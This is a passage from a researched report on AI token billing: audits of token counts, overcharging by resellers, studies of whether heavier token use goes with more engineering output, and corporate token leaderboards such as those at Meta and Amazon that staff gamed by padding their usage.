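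A provider that misreported tokens would break its own terms of service and risk its reputation. Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have taken such risks, including carmakers that falsified emissions data, and that small AI providers have less reputation to lose. These points make misreporting plausible, but they are not evidence that AI providers do it.

### Proposed audits

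Several research groups have designed audits that would not require providers to publish their models' reasoning. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that the provider turn each piece of hidden reasoning into a numerical fingerprint and commit to the whole set. An outside auditor then inspects a sample to check that the token count matches the bill and that the reasoning is relevant to the answer. In tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake. The audit can't run unless the provider agrees to produce the fingerprints.

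Wang and colleagues instead estimate the amount of hidden reasoning from the question and answer. In one test, their method came within 33% of the true count 64% of the time, while simpler methods did so less than half the time. The estimates are too imprecise to catch a 10% overcharge on a single answer, although some errors cancel out over many answers. The method also needs sample data from the provider to learn how much its model usually writes.

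For visible text, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes an audit that compares the reported number of tokens with the number the model would be expected to use for the same words. The auditor combines evidence from successive answers until it is strong enough to flag the provider. In the paper's experiments, this took fewer than about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider. The auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models may not want to share.

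*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found that a dishonest provider could defeat all three audits, because the provider supplies the evidence.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of signed records to make the evidence harder to manipulate when a broker passes an agent's calls on to a model provider. The customer first signs a policy, which might allow at most two calls to a named model. For each call, the broker and the provider both sign a record of the handover. The auditor matches these records one-to-one with the receipts on the bill, which exposes a broker that charges for one call twice and leaves out another. Specially protected hardware or a cryptographic proof then confirms the token count.

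In tests, the prototype added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. But even a perfect version would certify only that the agent made the calls and used the tokens, so a needless search would still produce a valid receipt.

### What researchers have observed

None of these researchers caught a provider reporting tokens that its model never generated. They showed in experiments what a dishonest provider could do.

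The clearest sign of actual overcharging comes from gateways, companies that resell access to many developers' models through one interface. For *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues bought access to OpenAI's GPT-4o through ten gateways, which they kept anonymous. They multiplied the tokens each gateway reported by its published prices and compared the total with what it charged. Eight gateways charged the right amount, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. OpenAI's own service charged exactly its listed prices.

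The larger gap is unlikely to be rounding. It could come from a software error, an undisclosed fee or deliberate overcharging, and the measurements can't show which. The comparison also relies on the token counts that the gateways report. One gateway reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI for a similar amount of input, and its bill still matched its published prices. The extra tokens could come from a different model, wordier answers or a false count.

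Customers can also pay more because they miss the caching discount. In 25-turn conversations, 48.7% of input tokens came from the cache on OpenAI's own service, compared with zero to 34.7% on the gateways. Caching matters a great deal for agents because they resend the same text on every turn. A reseller without caching could charge several times as much for the same run while reporting every token truthfully.

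Some resellers may not provide the model that the customer pays for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports tests of three unofficial services and finds evidence at some of their access points consistent with false claims about which model they provide. A customer could then pay a better model's price for a cheaper model, even if the token count on the bill is accurate.

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) screened 15 third-party services for signs of padding, where a company deliberately lengthens its answers, and found them in seven. They caution that these signs are not conclusive evidence of intent, because they could not see how the services were set up. Their definition of padding also includes undisclosed changes meant to improve answers, so some of the seven may have believed that customers wanted the extra text.

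## Whether heavier use goes with more output at work

A correct bill shows what a firm paid for, but not whether the people who used more tokens got more done. To find out, researchers have matched records of people's AI use with records of the code they produced. Programmers bundle their commits (saved changes) into pull requests, or proposals to change the shared code. A colleague usually reviews a pull request before merging it. Counts of commits and merged pull requests measure the quantity of output, not its quality.

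### The same engineer in different weeks

JetBrains routes its coding agents through an internal gateway that counts every token. Agarwal and colleagues matched those counts to the commits of 404 engineers from 29 June to 2 August 2026. The company had set no spending target, so the engineers had no obvious reason to inflate their usage, which staff at some other firms reportedly did.

Comparing engineers with one another can mislead. Suppose one engineer uses 10 million tokens a week and makes eight commits, while another uses 100 million and makes twelve. The second may have a different role, a larger project or a different way of working. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared each engineer's weeks with that engineer's own average, after removing effects shared by everyone in a given week, such as the release of a new model. This tests whether an engineer commits more in the weeks when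 they use more tokens.

They do, but only slightly. A week with twice an engineer's usual tokens had about 10% more commits. The estimated relationship is

commits ∝ tokens^0.13

Doubling the tokens goes with about 9% more commits (2^0.13 ≈ 1.09). Using ten times the tokens goes with about 35% more (10^0.13 ≈ 1.35), so each commit takes about 7.4 times as many tokens. The estimate is loose, with a 95% interval of 7% to 109% more commits for a tenfold increase in tokens, so even at the top of that range commits only about double.

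In the other direction, a week with twice the usual commits used about 20% more tokens. That figure could be too low because commits are a noisy measure of work. One engineer may save a day's changes in one commit and another in five. Agarwal and colleagues used lines of code to correct for this, which raised the figure to about 39%. Delay could also hide a link if tokens used one week led to commits the next, but the link between token use and commits was strongest on the same day and disappeared after about four working days.

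They also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits, so that output within each group was similar. Within each group, the week at the 90th percentile of token use used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as the week at the 10th. An engineer's role and team did not help to predict who would use the most, but the same people tended to be the heavy users throughout.

These results describe engineers who chose how much to use agents. If the link were causal, doubling everyone's token use would raise commits by about 10%, but a target that doubled use might well raise them by less, because the easiest way to use more tokens is to waste them. JetBrains is also unusual in that it makes AI coding tools, so some of the recorded use may have been engineers testing its own products.

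### Tokens that do not vary with commits

In weeks when engineers committed nothing, they still used about 77% as many tokens as in their average week. These weeks were uncommon and mostly belonged to light users, so they accounted for only 4% of all tokens. But in weeks when engineers did commit, they may also have used agents for work that never led to a commit, and the gateway does not record what each token was used for.

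Agarwal and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the spending that had no link to output. They worked out how each engineer's token use fell as commits fell, extended the curve to zero commits, and treated the predicted amount, about two fifths of all tokens, as spending that would have happened anyway. Two other curve shapes gave 63% and 89%, but they predicted far too much spending for the weeks that actually had no commits. The two-fifths estimate is still too high, because it includes the fixed amount of tokens needed to use an agent at all and the tokens used in preparing commits that the engineer wrote by hand.

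The share was 36% among the heaviest third of users and just over half among everyone else. The heaviest third accounted for 79% of all tokens. A cap on individual spending would therefore mostly affect the people whose use follows their output most closely.

### Heavier weeks at Microsoft

A much larger study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), found a stronger link between use and output. It followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. It measured use by interactions with Copilot (prompts, suggestions and accepted suggestions) and compared weeks in which the same engineer spent similar amounts of time coding and browsing.

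| Copilot interactions in the week | Completed pull requests, compared with a week of no use |
|---|---|
| 1–41 | 21% more |
| 42–164 | 39% more |
| 165 or more | 41% more |

Nearly all of the gain in completed pull requests came by the middle level of use. An engineer who went from there to the top level had no detectable further increase, so a manager who rewarded interactions would be encouraging more of them even where they mattered least. But the number of pull requests that touched seven or more files kept rising, from 47% more at the middle level to 70% more at the top.

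Engineers may use Copilot more in weeks when they would get a lot done anyway, and Heilman and colleagues ran several tests of this. If a team deadline drove both, an engineer's Copilot use should also go with more pull requests from teammates, but the increase was only 1% or 2%. If the engineer was just in the mood to use AI, pull requests should also rise with use of Copilot in Word and Outlook, but that relationship was almost flat. The tests cannot detect weeks when the engineer had easier tasks or more enthusiasm. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

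*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers Microsoft's later rollout of command-line agents. It makes the same kind of comparison but measures use in days. Engineers again merged more in weeks when they used the agents more, though the increase may partly reflect a change in the work they took on.

The Microsoft results don't conflict with those from JetBrains, because counting days and interactions is different from counting tokens. An engineer can raise the token count a hundredfold in one interaction by giving an agent a long task. People who use the tools regularly seem to produce more than they do without them, but beyond that point the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much more they produce.

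### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on tokens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The paper does not name the company.

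This is the closest thing to a field test of an activity target, though the company targeted a count of output and didn't require anyone to use a certain number of tokens.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude Code spending per developer per month (from July 2025) | $42 | $856 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
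| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Over ten months, pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold. Merged pull requests rose 2.31-fold on the company's own measure, which includes engineers who produced nothing in a given month.

He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase came from AI by using differences in when developers started using it. They compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. It was higher among those who had used AI more, reaching 1.46 times the original level at the average usage of April 2026. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, among users and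 non-users alike. AI might have caused this too, in ways the comparison cannot detect, such as automated review, so He and colleagues put its total effect between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18% for starting to use AI, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The comparison group also included some AI use, because about a third of the developers with no recorded use had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

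### Whether the engineers gamed the target

He and colleagues found no sign that the number of pull requests rose because developers split their work into smaller ones. Pull requests got larger, and the share that changed ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than the total, so the extra pull requests were not mainly housekeeping. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

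Larger pull requests may not mean more output. Lines per pull request rose while the number of files stayed the same, which could mean that AI writes wordier code.

He and colleagues also argue that a response to pressure would have shown up soon after the announcement, when output rose by only about 10%. But pressure can build as a deadline approaches. The steep rise that reached everyone came in early 2026, a few months before the twelve-month deadline, and the records don't show how much of it came from a late push to meet the target rather than from better models or new review tools.

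### The cost in review and in tokens

The clearest damage was to code review, which the target did not count. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Reviewers left written comments on about as many pull requests per month as before and approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company sent much of the remaining work to AI reviewers and eventually approved some pull requests automatically.

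This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts when an employer rewards one part of a job and not another. It also made merged pull requests a weaker measure of output. They had been fairly good evidence because a colleague had to agree to each one, but by April 2026 almost a third had no human review.

It is unclear whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and pull request authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are reasonable signs that quality did not collapse, but they would miss security holes, slow decay in the code, and defects that customers had not yet found. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, but a merge rate is weak evidence about quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

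Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the cost per pull request rose about twelvefold, from roughly $1.60 to $19. He et al. call this a lower limit on the cost because it leaves out Cursor, which many developers used earlier. It is a lower limit, but leaving out Cursor could exaggerate the growth, since the company was replacing Cursor with Claude Code. If Cursor had cost $40 per developer in July 2025 and nothing by April 2026, total spending on the two tools would have risen about tenfold.

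Spending of $856 a month per developer is small beside an engineer's salary, even though the cost of a pull request rose twelvefold. Each developer produced about 18 more pull requests a month than in July for an extra $814, or about $45 per additional pull request. If the tokens caused the increase in pull requests and the changes were worth having, the company got a bargain. It may not have if reviewers approved code that someone will have to repair.

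### From written code to shipped software

Customers do not benefit from a pull request until the company ships it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

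The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
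| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at nearly every stage from writing code to releasing it. A company would report a seventeenfold improvement if it counted lines of code and a 30% improvement if it counted releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, this stage produces G times as much:

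G = [θA^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

θ measures how much a stage depends on the one before it: a 1% increase in the earlier stage's output raises the later stage's output by θ%. The exponents follow from the paper's estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If θ is one half, 2.8 times as many commits would produce only 1.24 times as much output at the next stage, and an unlimited supply would produce 1.26 times as much. Once reviewers are the bottleneck, more code hardly helps. The company with the doubling target got past that limit by changing the review stage.

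Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in four marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The added apps may be of poor quality, or users may need longer to find them.

The GitHub data cover public projects, not the private code that most companies write for themselves or their customers. A count of releases also misses any increase in what each release contains. The matching accounts for how active developers were beforehand, but someone may adopt an agent because they are about to start a large project, which would make the agent seem to raise output more than it does.

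### Dollars per merged pull request

Companies that sell tools for tracking developers have data from many employers but disclose only part of their methods. Jellyfish's *Is tokenmaxxing cost effective?* reports that, in the first quarter of 2026, the fifth of developers who spent least each used about $3 worth of tokens and merged 11 pull requests. The fifth who spent most each used $1,822 worth and merged 23. The cost per merged pull request ranged from $0.28 in the lowest tier to $89.32 in the highest. According to the software company WorkOS, the sample covered 12,000 developers at 200 companies.

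Agarwal and colleagues describe two other commercial sources. Weave found that merged output per dollar fell by about 70% during 2026. A Faros AI report was among those that found the higher output came with more bugs, more rewriting of recent code or lower acceptance.

These vendors and the academic studies report the same general pattern. The table puts several results on a common scale by assuming that output rises by the same percentage each time spending doubles.

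| Comparison | Extra output that goes with ten times the spending |
|---|---|
| Same engineer, different weeks, at JetBrains | 35% |
| Different engineers at JetBrains | 30% |
| Jellyfish, developers grouped by spending | 40% |
| Company with the doubling target, July 2025 to April 2026 | 50% |

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the first three figures. For the last, they give "at most 76%", which compares the 2.09-fold rise since early 2025 with the rise in spending since July. Using the same months for both gives about 50%.

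Cost per merged pull request is a poor guide to return on investment, although vendors present it as one. Agarwal and colleagues give several reasons, and the simplest is that the figure improves whenever an engineer has a busy week. Suppose someone normally makes eight commits with $80 of tokens, or $10 per commit. In a week with sixteen commits, the JetBrains results imply about $96 of tokens, or $6 per commit. The engineer looks 40% more efficient without having used the agent any differently. The figure is also unstable for the engineers managers are most likely to look at. Of the 34 engineers with the highest token use per commit in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were also in that group in even-numbered weeks.

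The ratio also includes tokens spent on work that never becomes a pull request, and pull requests written mostly by hand. An engineer who spends $50 finding out that a planned feature would not work adds $50 to the cost and no pull requests, although the discovery may have saved a month of work. Jellyfish's lightest users spent only $3 on tokens in the whole quarter, so they must have written nearly everything by hand. The $0.28 therefore leaves out almost the entire cost of their pull requests, which was their paid time.

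A new model can change the number of tokens used per commit by itself. At JetBrains, weeks spent entirely on a newly released model had about 45% more tokens than weeks without it, at the same number of commits. To a manager watching tokens per commit, efficiency would appear to fall sharply in the month of a release. The extra tokens could still have produced better code, which a commit count doesn't measure. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), which counts pull requests merged within seven days, reports as its main result that a better model does not necessarily bring more merged work.

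Like the outcome-max score, Weave's 70% fall is based on an average, so it doesn't show whether the additional work was worth the additional spending. If output rises with spending as it did at JetBrains, a firm that quadruples its spending gets about 20% more output, and its output per dollar falls by 70% even if every extra token is useful.

### Work that never becomes a commit

Defenders of heavy use can reply that commits are the wrong thing to count. Agents also help people read unfamiliar code, plan a project, analyse data or learn a new tool, and much of that work never results in a commit.

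A JetBrains survey of its employees during the same period supports this. Technical staff had used a coding agent for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, compared with 63% for coding. About half mentioned data analysis or brainstorming, and 44% mentioned research. Those who had used the agent only for coding reported saving a median of three hours that week, while those who reported two or more other activities reported saving a median of ten. In 58% of evaluations, the agent had let them finish something in the past month that they would otherwise have skipped.

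Records of ordinary use support the same conclusion. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million users' GitHub Copilot activity over one week in June 2026. It sorted by type everything an agent did between a user's request and the final answer.

| What the agent mainly did | Share of requests | Median calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read and searched code at length | 30.5% | 9 |
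| Answered without using tools | 20.2% | 1 |
| Edited code, often with a build or test | 19.0% | 5 |
| Shorter rounds of mostly reading | 13.2% | 4 |
| Retried after repeated failures | 9.1% | 36 |
| Ran commands | 8.1% | 7 |

Only about a fifth of requests were mainly about editing code. Some of the reading no doubt prepared for later edits, but a count of commits leaves out the rest. Token use also depends on the type of work. The median was 23,000 tokens per request for people who only asked questions and 1.1 million for those who set agents on long tasks, so a ranking by tokens would mostly separate people by how they use the tool.

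The same table also gives reason for caution. If every request used the median number of calls for its type, the 9% that ran into repeated failures would account for about 40% of all calls to the model. Some of those retries end in a working program, and an error message can help the agent find the fault, but Liu and colleagues had no data on results and could not say how often this happens. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) does link activity to results. For most kinds of task, the agent took fewer steps in its first attempt on pull requests that people merged than on those they did not. Harder tasks probably take more steps and fail more often, so the extra steps may not be the cause of the failures. For new features, merged pull requests took more steps once the rounds of revision were included.

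The survey measured whether someone used an agent for research, not how many tokens the research took, and JetBrains could not link the answers to the usage records. People also misjudge how much time they save. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial of early-2025 tools in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. When staff described how they had lost time, 49% of the answers mentioned wrong or low-quality output. Colleagues lose time too, since 55% of respondents had handled material from others that they suspected was AI-generated, at an average of 1.6 hours a week.

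So the weak link between tokens and commits shows that tokens are a poor measure of output, but leaves open whether the tokens were wasted. An engineer might use the same number of tokens every week on research that always proves valuable, while commits rise and fall with the stage of the project. The correlation would then be zero even though no tokens were wasted. The correlation would also be zero if the agent used those tokens without making progress.

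If the uncounted work were mostly preparation for later coding, heavy use should lead to more commits afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. A day of heavy token use without a commit was followed by about 15% more commits than a day of light use without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heavy weeks without a commit were followed by 150% more commits than light ones, but many of the light weeks may have belonged to people who were partly on leave and still catching up the week after. Five weeks of data are also too few to show whether research or a prototype proves useful three months later.

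## Companies that ranked staff by token use

By early 2026, several large companies were counting tokens per employee and letting staff compare their totals, and reporters began to hear from people who were raising their counts on purpose. JetBrains, a much smaller company, set no target for its engineers' token use.

### Meta's Claudeonomics

Meta told staff in November 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation the following year, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, quoted by Parekh in *AI*. An employee then used company data to build a leaderboard of token use on the company's intranet and named it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the leaderboard covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend".

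In 30 days, the staff on the leaderboard used more than 60 trillion tokens, and the top user accounted for 281 billion. That averages over 100,000 tokens a second, equivalent to an agent with 100,000 tokens of context making about one call every second. Only a group of agents running mostly unattended could use that many. OpenAI also had a staff leaderboard, where the top-ranked employee used 210 billion tokens in one week in March.

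Some of Meta's large unattended agent jobs apparently were not useful, though such jobs can be. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* repeats The Information's finding that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their token totals. Gergely interviewed a few Meta engineers for *The Pulse*, an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. They said people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work, which colleagues could see by reading the recorded prompts. One also blamed some service outages on careless AI-written code.

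The leaderboard closed in April, within two days of The Information's report. According to the notice on the page, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. Meta kept a separate official dashboard of engineers' token use.

Nobody outside Meta knows what the tokens cost. Gergely estimates $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, which implies $15 per million tokens. Munis uses $5 per million to estimate that the top user's tokens cost $1.4 million. At that rate, all the tokens would cost about $300 million. Both totals ignore the caching discount. If 99.3% of the tokens were cached input at a tenth of the price, as in the Claude Code deployment described earlier, the $300 million estimate would fall to about $32 million. Even an exact figure would not show how much of the money went to useful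 work.

### Amazon's KiroRank

The Financial Times reported in May that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards. Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use AI Tools* (2026) reproduces part of that report. Employees said colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary tasks and so use more tokens. Amazon had told staff it would not use the figures in performance evaluations, but several employees did not believe it, and one said "managers are looking at it."

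Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon closed one of the leaderboards, KiroRank, on 29 May. It had ranked people by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon announced that the ranking had succeeded in encouraging staff to use AI. Several employees told the news site 404 Media they suspected that Amazon closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged waste, and some admitted to cheating.

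One of these employees had been told in a performance review that they were not using AI enough, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Workers could automate their prompts to generate a lot of activity unrelated to their jobs, and the employee called perfecting this "the most fun I've had at work". Amazon's spokesperson replied that employees had created KiroRank as a beta project, that it was never an approved tool, and that the company does not track AI use as a performance metric. Both accounts could be true, since a manager can bring up an employee's AI use in a review without a policy requiring it.

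Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. He said that people had built the leaderboard with good intentions but that it had led to extra costs. Amazon switched from raw token counts to "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as AI-generated code that is useful.

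On 27 October, Amazon published engineering guidelines telling developers and managers that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that the company still expects AI to be central to software engineering.

### Microsoft and Salesforce

Since January 2026, Microsoft has had an internal dashboard of its heaviest token users, Gergely reports. Some of its most senior engineers were in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code before. Vice presidents who spent most of the day in meetings made the top 20.

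A fairly new Microsoft engineer told Gergely they padded their token use to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to reach the top of the ranking. The engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features nobody planned to release, and gave it tasks that were quicker to do by hand. This wastes working time as well as tokens. At $80 an hour, losing ten minutes a day would cost about $280 a month.

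Salesforce set a minimum for spending on AI tools. An engineer there described a desktop widget that showed each person's spending and the minimum, which was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Gergely treats these as monthly amounts. Staff could also look up any colleague's spending, and many did so and aimed slightly higher than their peers. Some asked the tools for software unrelated to their work.

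When employees aim just above the average, they push it up. If everyone used 5% more tokens each month than the previous month's average, token use would rise by almost 80% in a year, even if nobody wanted to come first and the official minimum never changed.

### Why staff raised their counts

Some people inflated their token use for status. Meta's titles and Amazon's digital badges cost almost nothing to award, and many of the comments under Amazon's closure notice asked for the ranking to come back. But status mostly motivates people who have a chance of winning. Meta's list had room for only 0.3% of the staff it covered, so most employees had little reason to compete. Those who did compete could run up enormous totals because the ranking had no upper limit.

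Fear of looking like a low user can affect many more people. The Microsoft engineer and the Salesforce staff wanted to be unremarkable, so they needed only modest padding. Layoffs add to the fear. In July, 26 Meta workers sued the company, alleging that it had used token dashboards, among other data, to choose whom to lay off (Fortune, 2026). They also allege that this disproportionately affected people on medical, parental or family leave, who could not build up their scores while away. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* notes that the court refused a temporary restraining order but left open the possibility of an injunction once it had more evidence.

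Token counts can also mislead managers who treat them as a measure of effort, even if nobody inflates them. At Meta, token use was one of hundreds of measures in the performance management system, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese news article based on The Information's reporting. The vice presidents near the top of Microsoft's dashboard may have found good uses for agents, but their totals can't mean that they did more engineering than people who code all day.

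Jensen Huang said that an engineer on $500,000 a year should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. He gave no period for the tokens, but days earlier he had spoken of an annual token budget worth about half of base pay, so the figure is per year, or about $20,800 a month. If an engineer's output was previously worth exactly their salary, they would have to produce 50% more to justify that cost. Huang expected a tenfold gain. At JetBrains, using ten times as many tokens was associated with about 35% more commits.

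### Named and anonymous sources

The companies and their executives mostly speak to policy, while the accounts of padding come from staff who asked reporters not to name them.

| Company | Named executives or official statements | Unnamed staff |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | How the leaderboard closed; later memos on evaluation | Throwaway work, outages |
| Amazon | Treadwell on pointless use and extra costs; the company's denial that use affects evaluations | Trivial tasks, automated prompts, pressure from managers |
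| Microsoft | An executive's email on budgets | Padding to avoid looking like a low user |
| Salesforce | None | Minimum spending, unrelated projects, aiming above average |

Treadwell's remark is the best evidence that padding went beyond a few people joking, because an Amazon executive had little reason to exaggerate it, but the remark reached the public through a newspaper's account of an internal message. The number of articles is also a poor measure of the evidence, because most of the Meta coverage is based on reporting by The Information and much of the Amazon coverage on reporting by the Financial Times. Gergely and 404 Media did conduct their own interviews.

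The staff accounts are credible because people at different companies describe similar tricks, and some admit to using them, but they don't establish how common padding was. Reporters could have found plenty of stories whether 1% of Meta's staff (850 people) had done it or 30% had. A company could estimate the rate better from its own records by checking whether token use fell after a leaderboard closed while the amount of finished work stayed the same.

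### The case for a leaderboard

Defenders can accept that people padded their token use and still think the rankings were worthwhile. Token counts are easy to collect because the provider already keeps them for billing, and ranking staff by them gives hesitant employees a reason to experiment. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, said that people are rigid in how they work and that most will not try something new without an incentive. The reports from Amazon nevertheless worried Luria.

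Conaway (2026) sets out the case for token leaderboards in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, Google's research programme on software teams. In a DORA survey, about 30% of developers trusted AI output little or not at all. A team can't benefit from tools that nobody tries, and a leaderboard is a fairly low-stakes way to get people started. It can also help a team find heavy users who have good methods to teach their colleagues.

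Early waste can be a reasonable price for this learning. Suppose a ranking leads 1,000 engineers to waste $100 of tokens each per month for three months, or $300,000. If 100 of them learn something that saves two hours a week, at $80 an hour, the company recovers the money in about 19 weeks. But if the ranking stays up, the waste continues at $100,000 a month, while the time saved is worth only about $69,000 a month. The case for a temporary leaderboard is much stronger than the case for a permanent one, but it assumes those 100 engineers wouldn't have soon learned the same thing anyway.

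A token ranking is also a poor way to get hesitant staff to start using agents. Someone who has never used an agent is unlikely to start because a colleague has used 281 billion tokens. Amazon's target of 80% weekly use suits the goal of adoption better, because a person who has used the tool that week gains nothing by padding their use. At Microsoft, staff with a middle level of use already showed nearly all the increase in completed pull requests.

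Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, offered a different defence, saying that Meta's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. If so, Meta paid twice as much for at least five times the output. But this was one engineer, selected for being the best, and Bosworth did not explain how Meta measured the gain. Other staff who spent as much would not gain that engineer's skill or workload. Bosworth seems to have recognised this, telling staff in an April memo quoted in 龙's article that token use was not in itself a measure of impact.

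A long-serving Meta engineer told Gergely that the real aim may have been to collect records of agents at work, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. This is speculation, and padded token use would have made many of the records less useful.

Shopify, an online shopping company, is the most encouraging example. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing with the tokens, so anyone padding their use would have had to explain it. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Thawar also found it more informative to look at who had the highest cost per token, because those people were often doing in-depth work. Gergely thinks the approach worked, but the evidence is Thawar's own account, which includes no figures on output.

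Conaway concludes that the harms of token leaderboards largely outweigh their benefits. Besides waste, the harms include stress, poorly reviewed code and people withholding their best prompts to stay ahead of colleagues. The conclusion goes against Google's commercial interest, because Google sells AI. However, Conaway relies on Gergely for the claim about padding and does not independently confirm it. Conaway suggests measuring tokens by team, application or type of use instead of comparing individuals.

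### From leaderboards to budgets

Rising bills did at least as much as padding to end the rankings. Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, said in April that the company had spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Uber had encouraged use with leaderboards that ranked teams, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Uber capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*). That comes to $18,000 a year, about a fourteenth of what Huang recommended for a well-paid engineer.

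A budget set before agents became popular could run out because people found them useful, so Uber's overspending is not evidence that its staff were padding their token use. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, said in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) that token costs at many large clients were doubling almost every other month. An unplanned $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers adds $4 million to a company's monthly costs.

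Other companies set limits too. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T restricts some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, Meta is reining in spending on Anthropic's and other tools, and Walmart caps use. *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from June that Google was limiting the tokens it provided to Meta.

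Microsoft gave each division a token budget in July. Executive vice president Jay Parikh told staff by email that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for", as first reported in 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* reports that Microsoft also made a cheaper OpenAI model its internal default. Many engineers spend between hundreds and a few thousand dollars a month, with no individual target, according to internal guidance quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’*.

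In *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an unnamed executive said their company's token spending had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, but that it did not want people to stop using AI.

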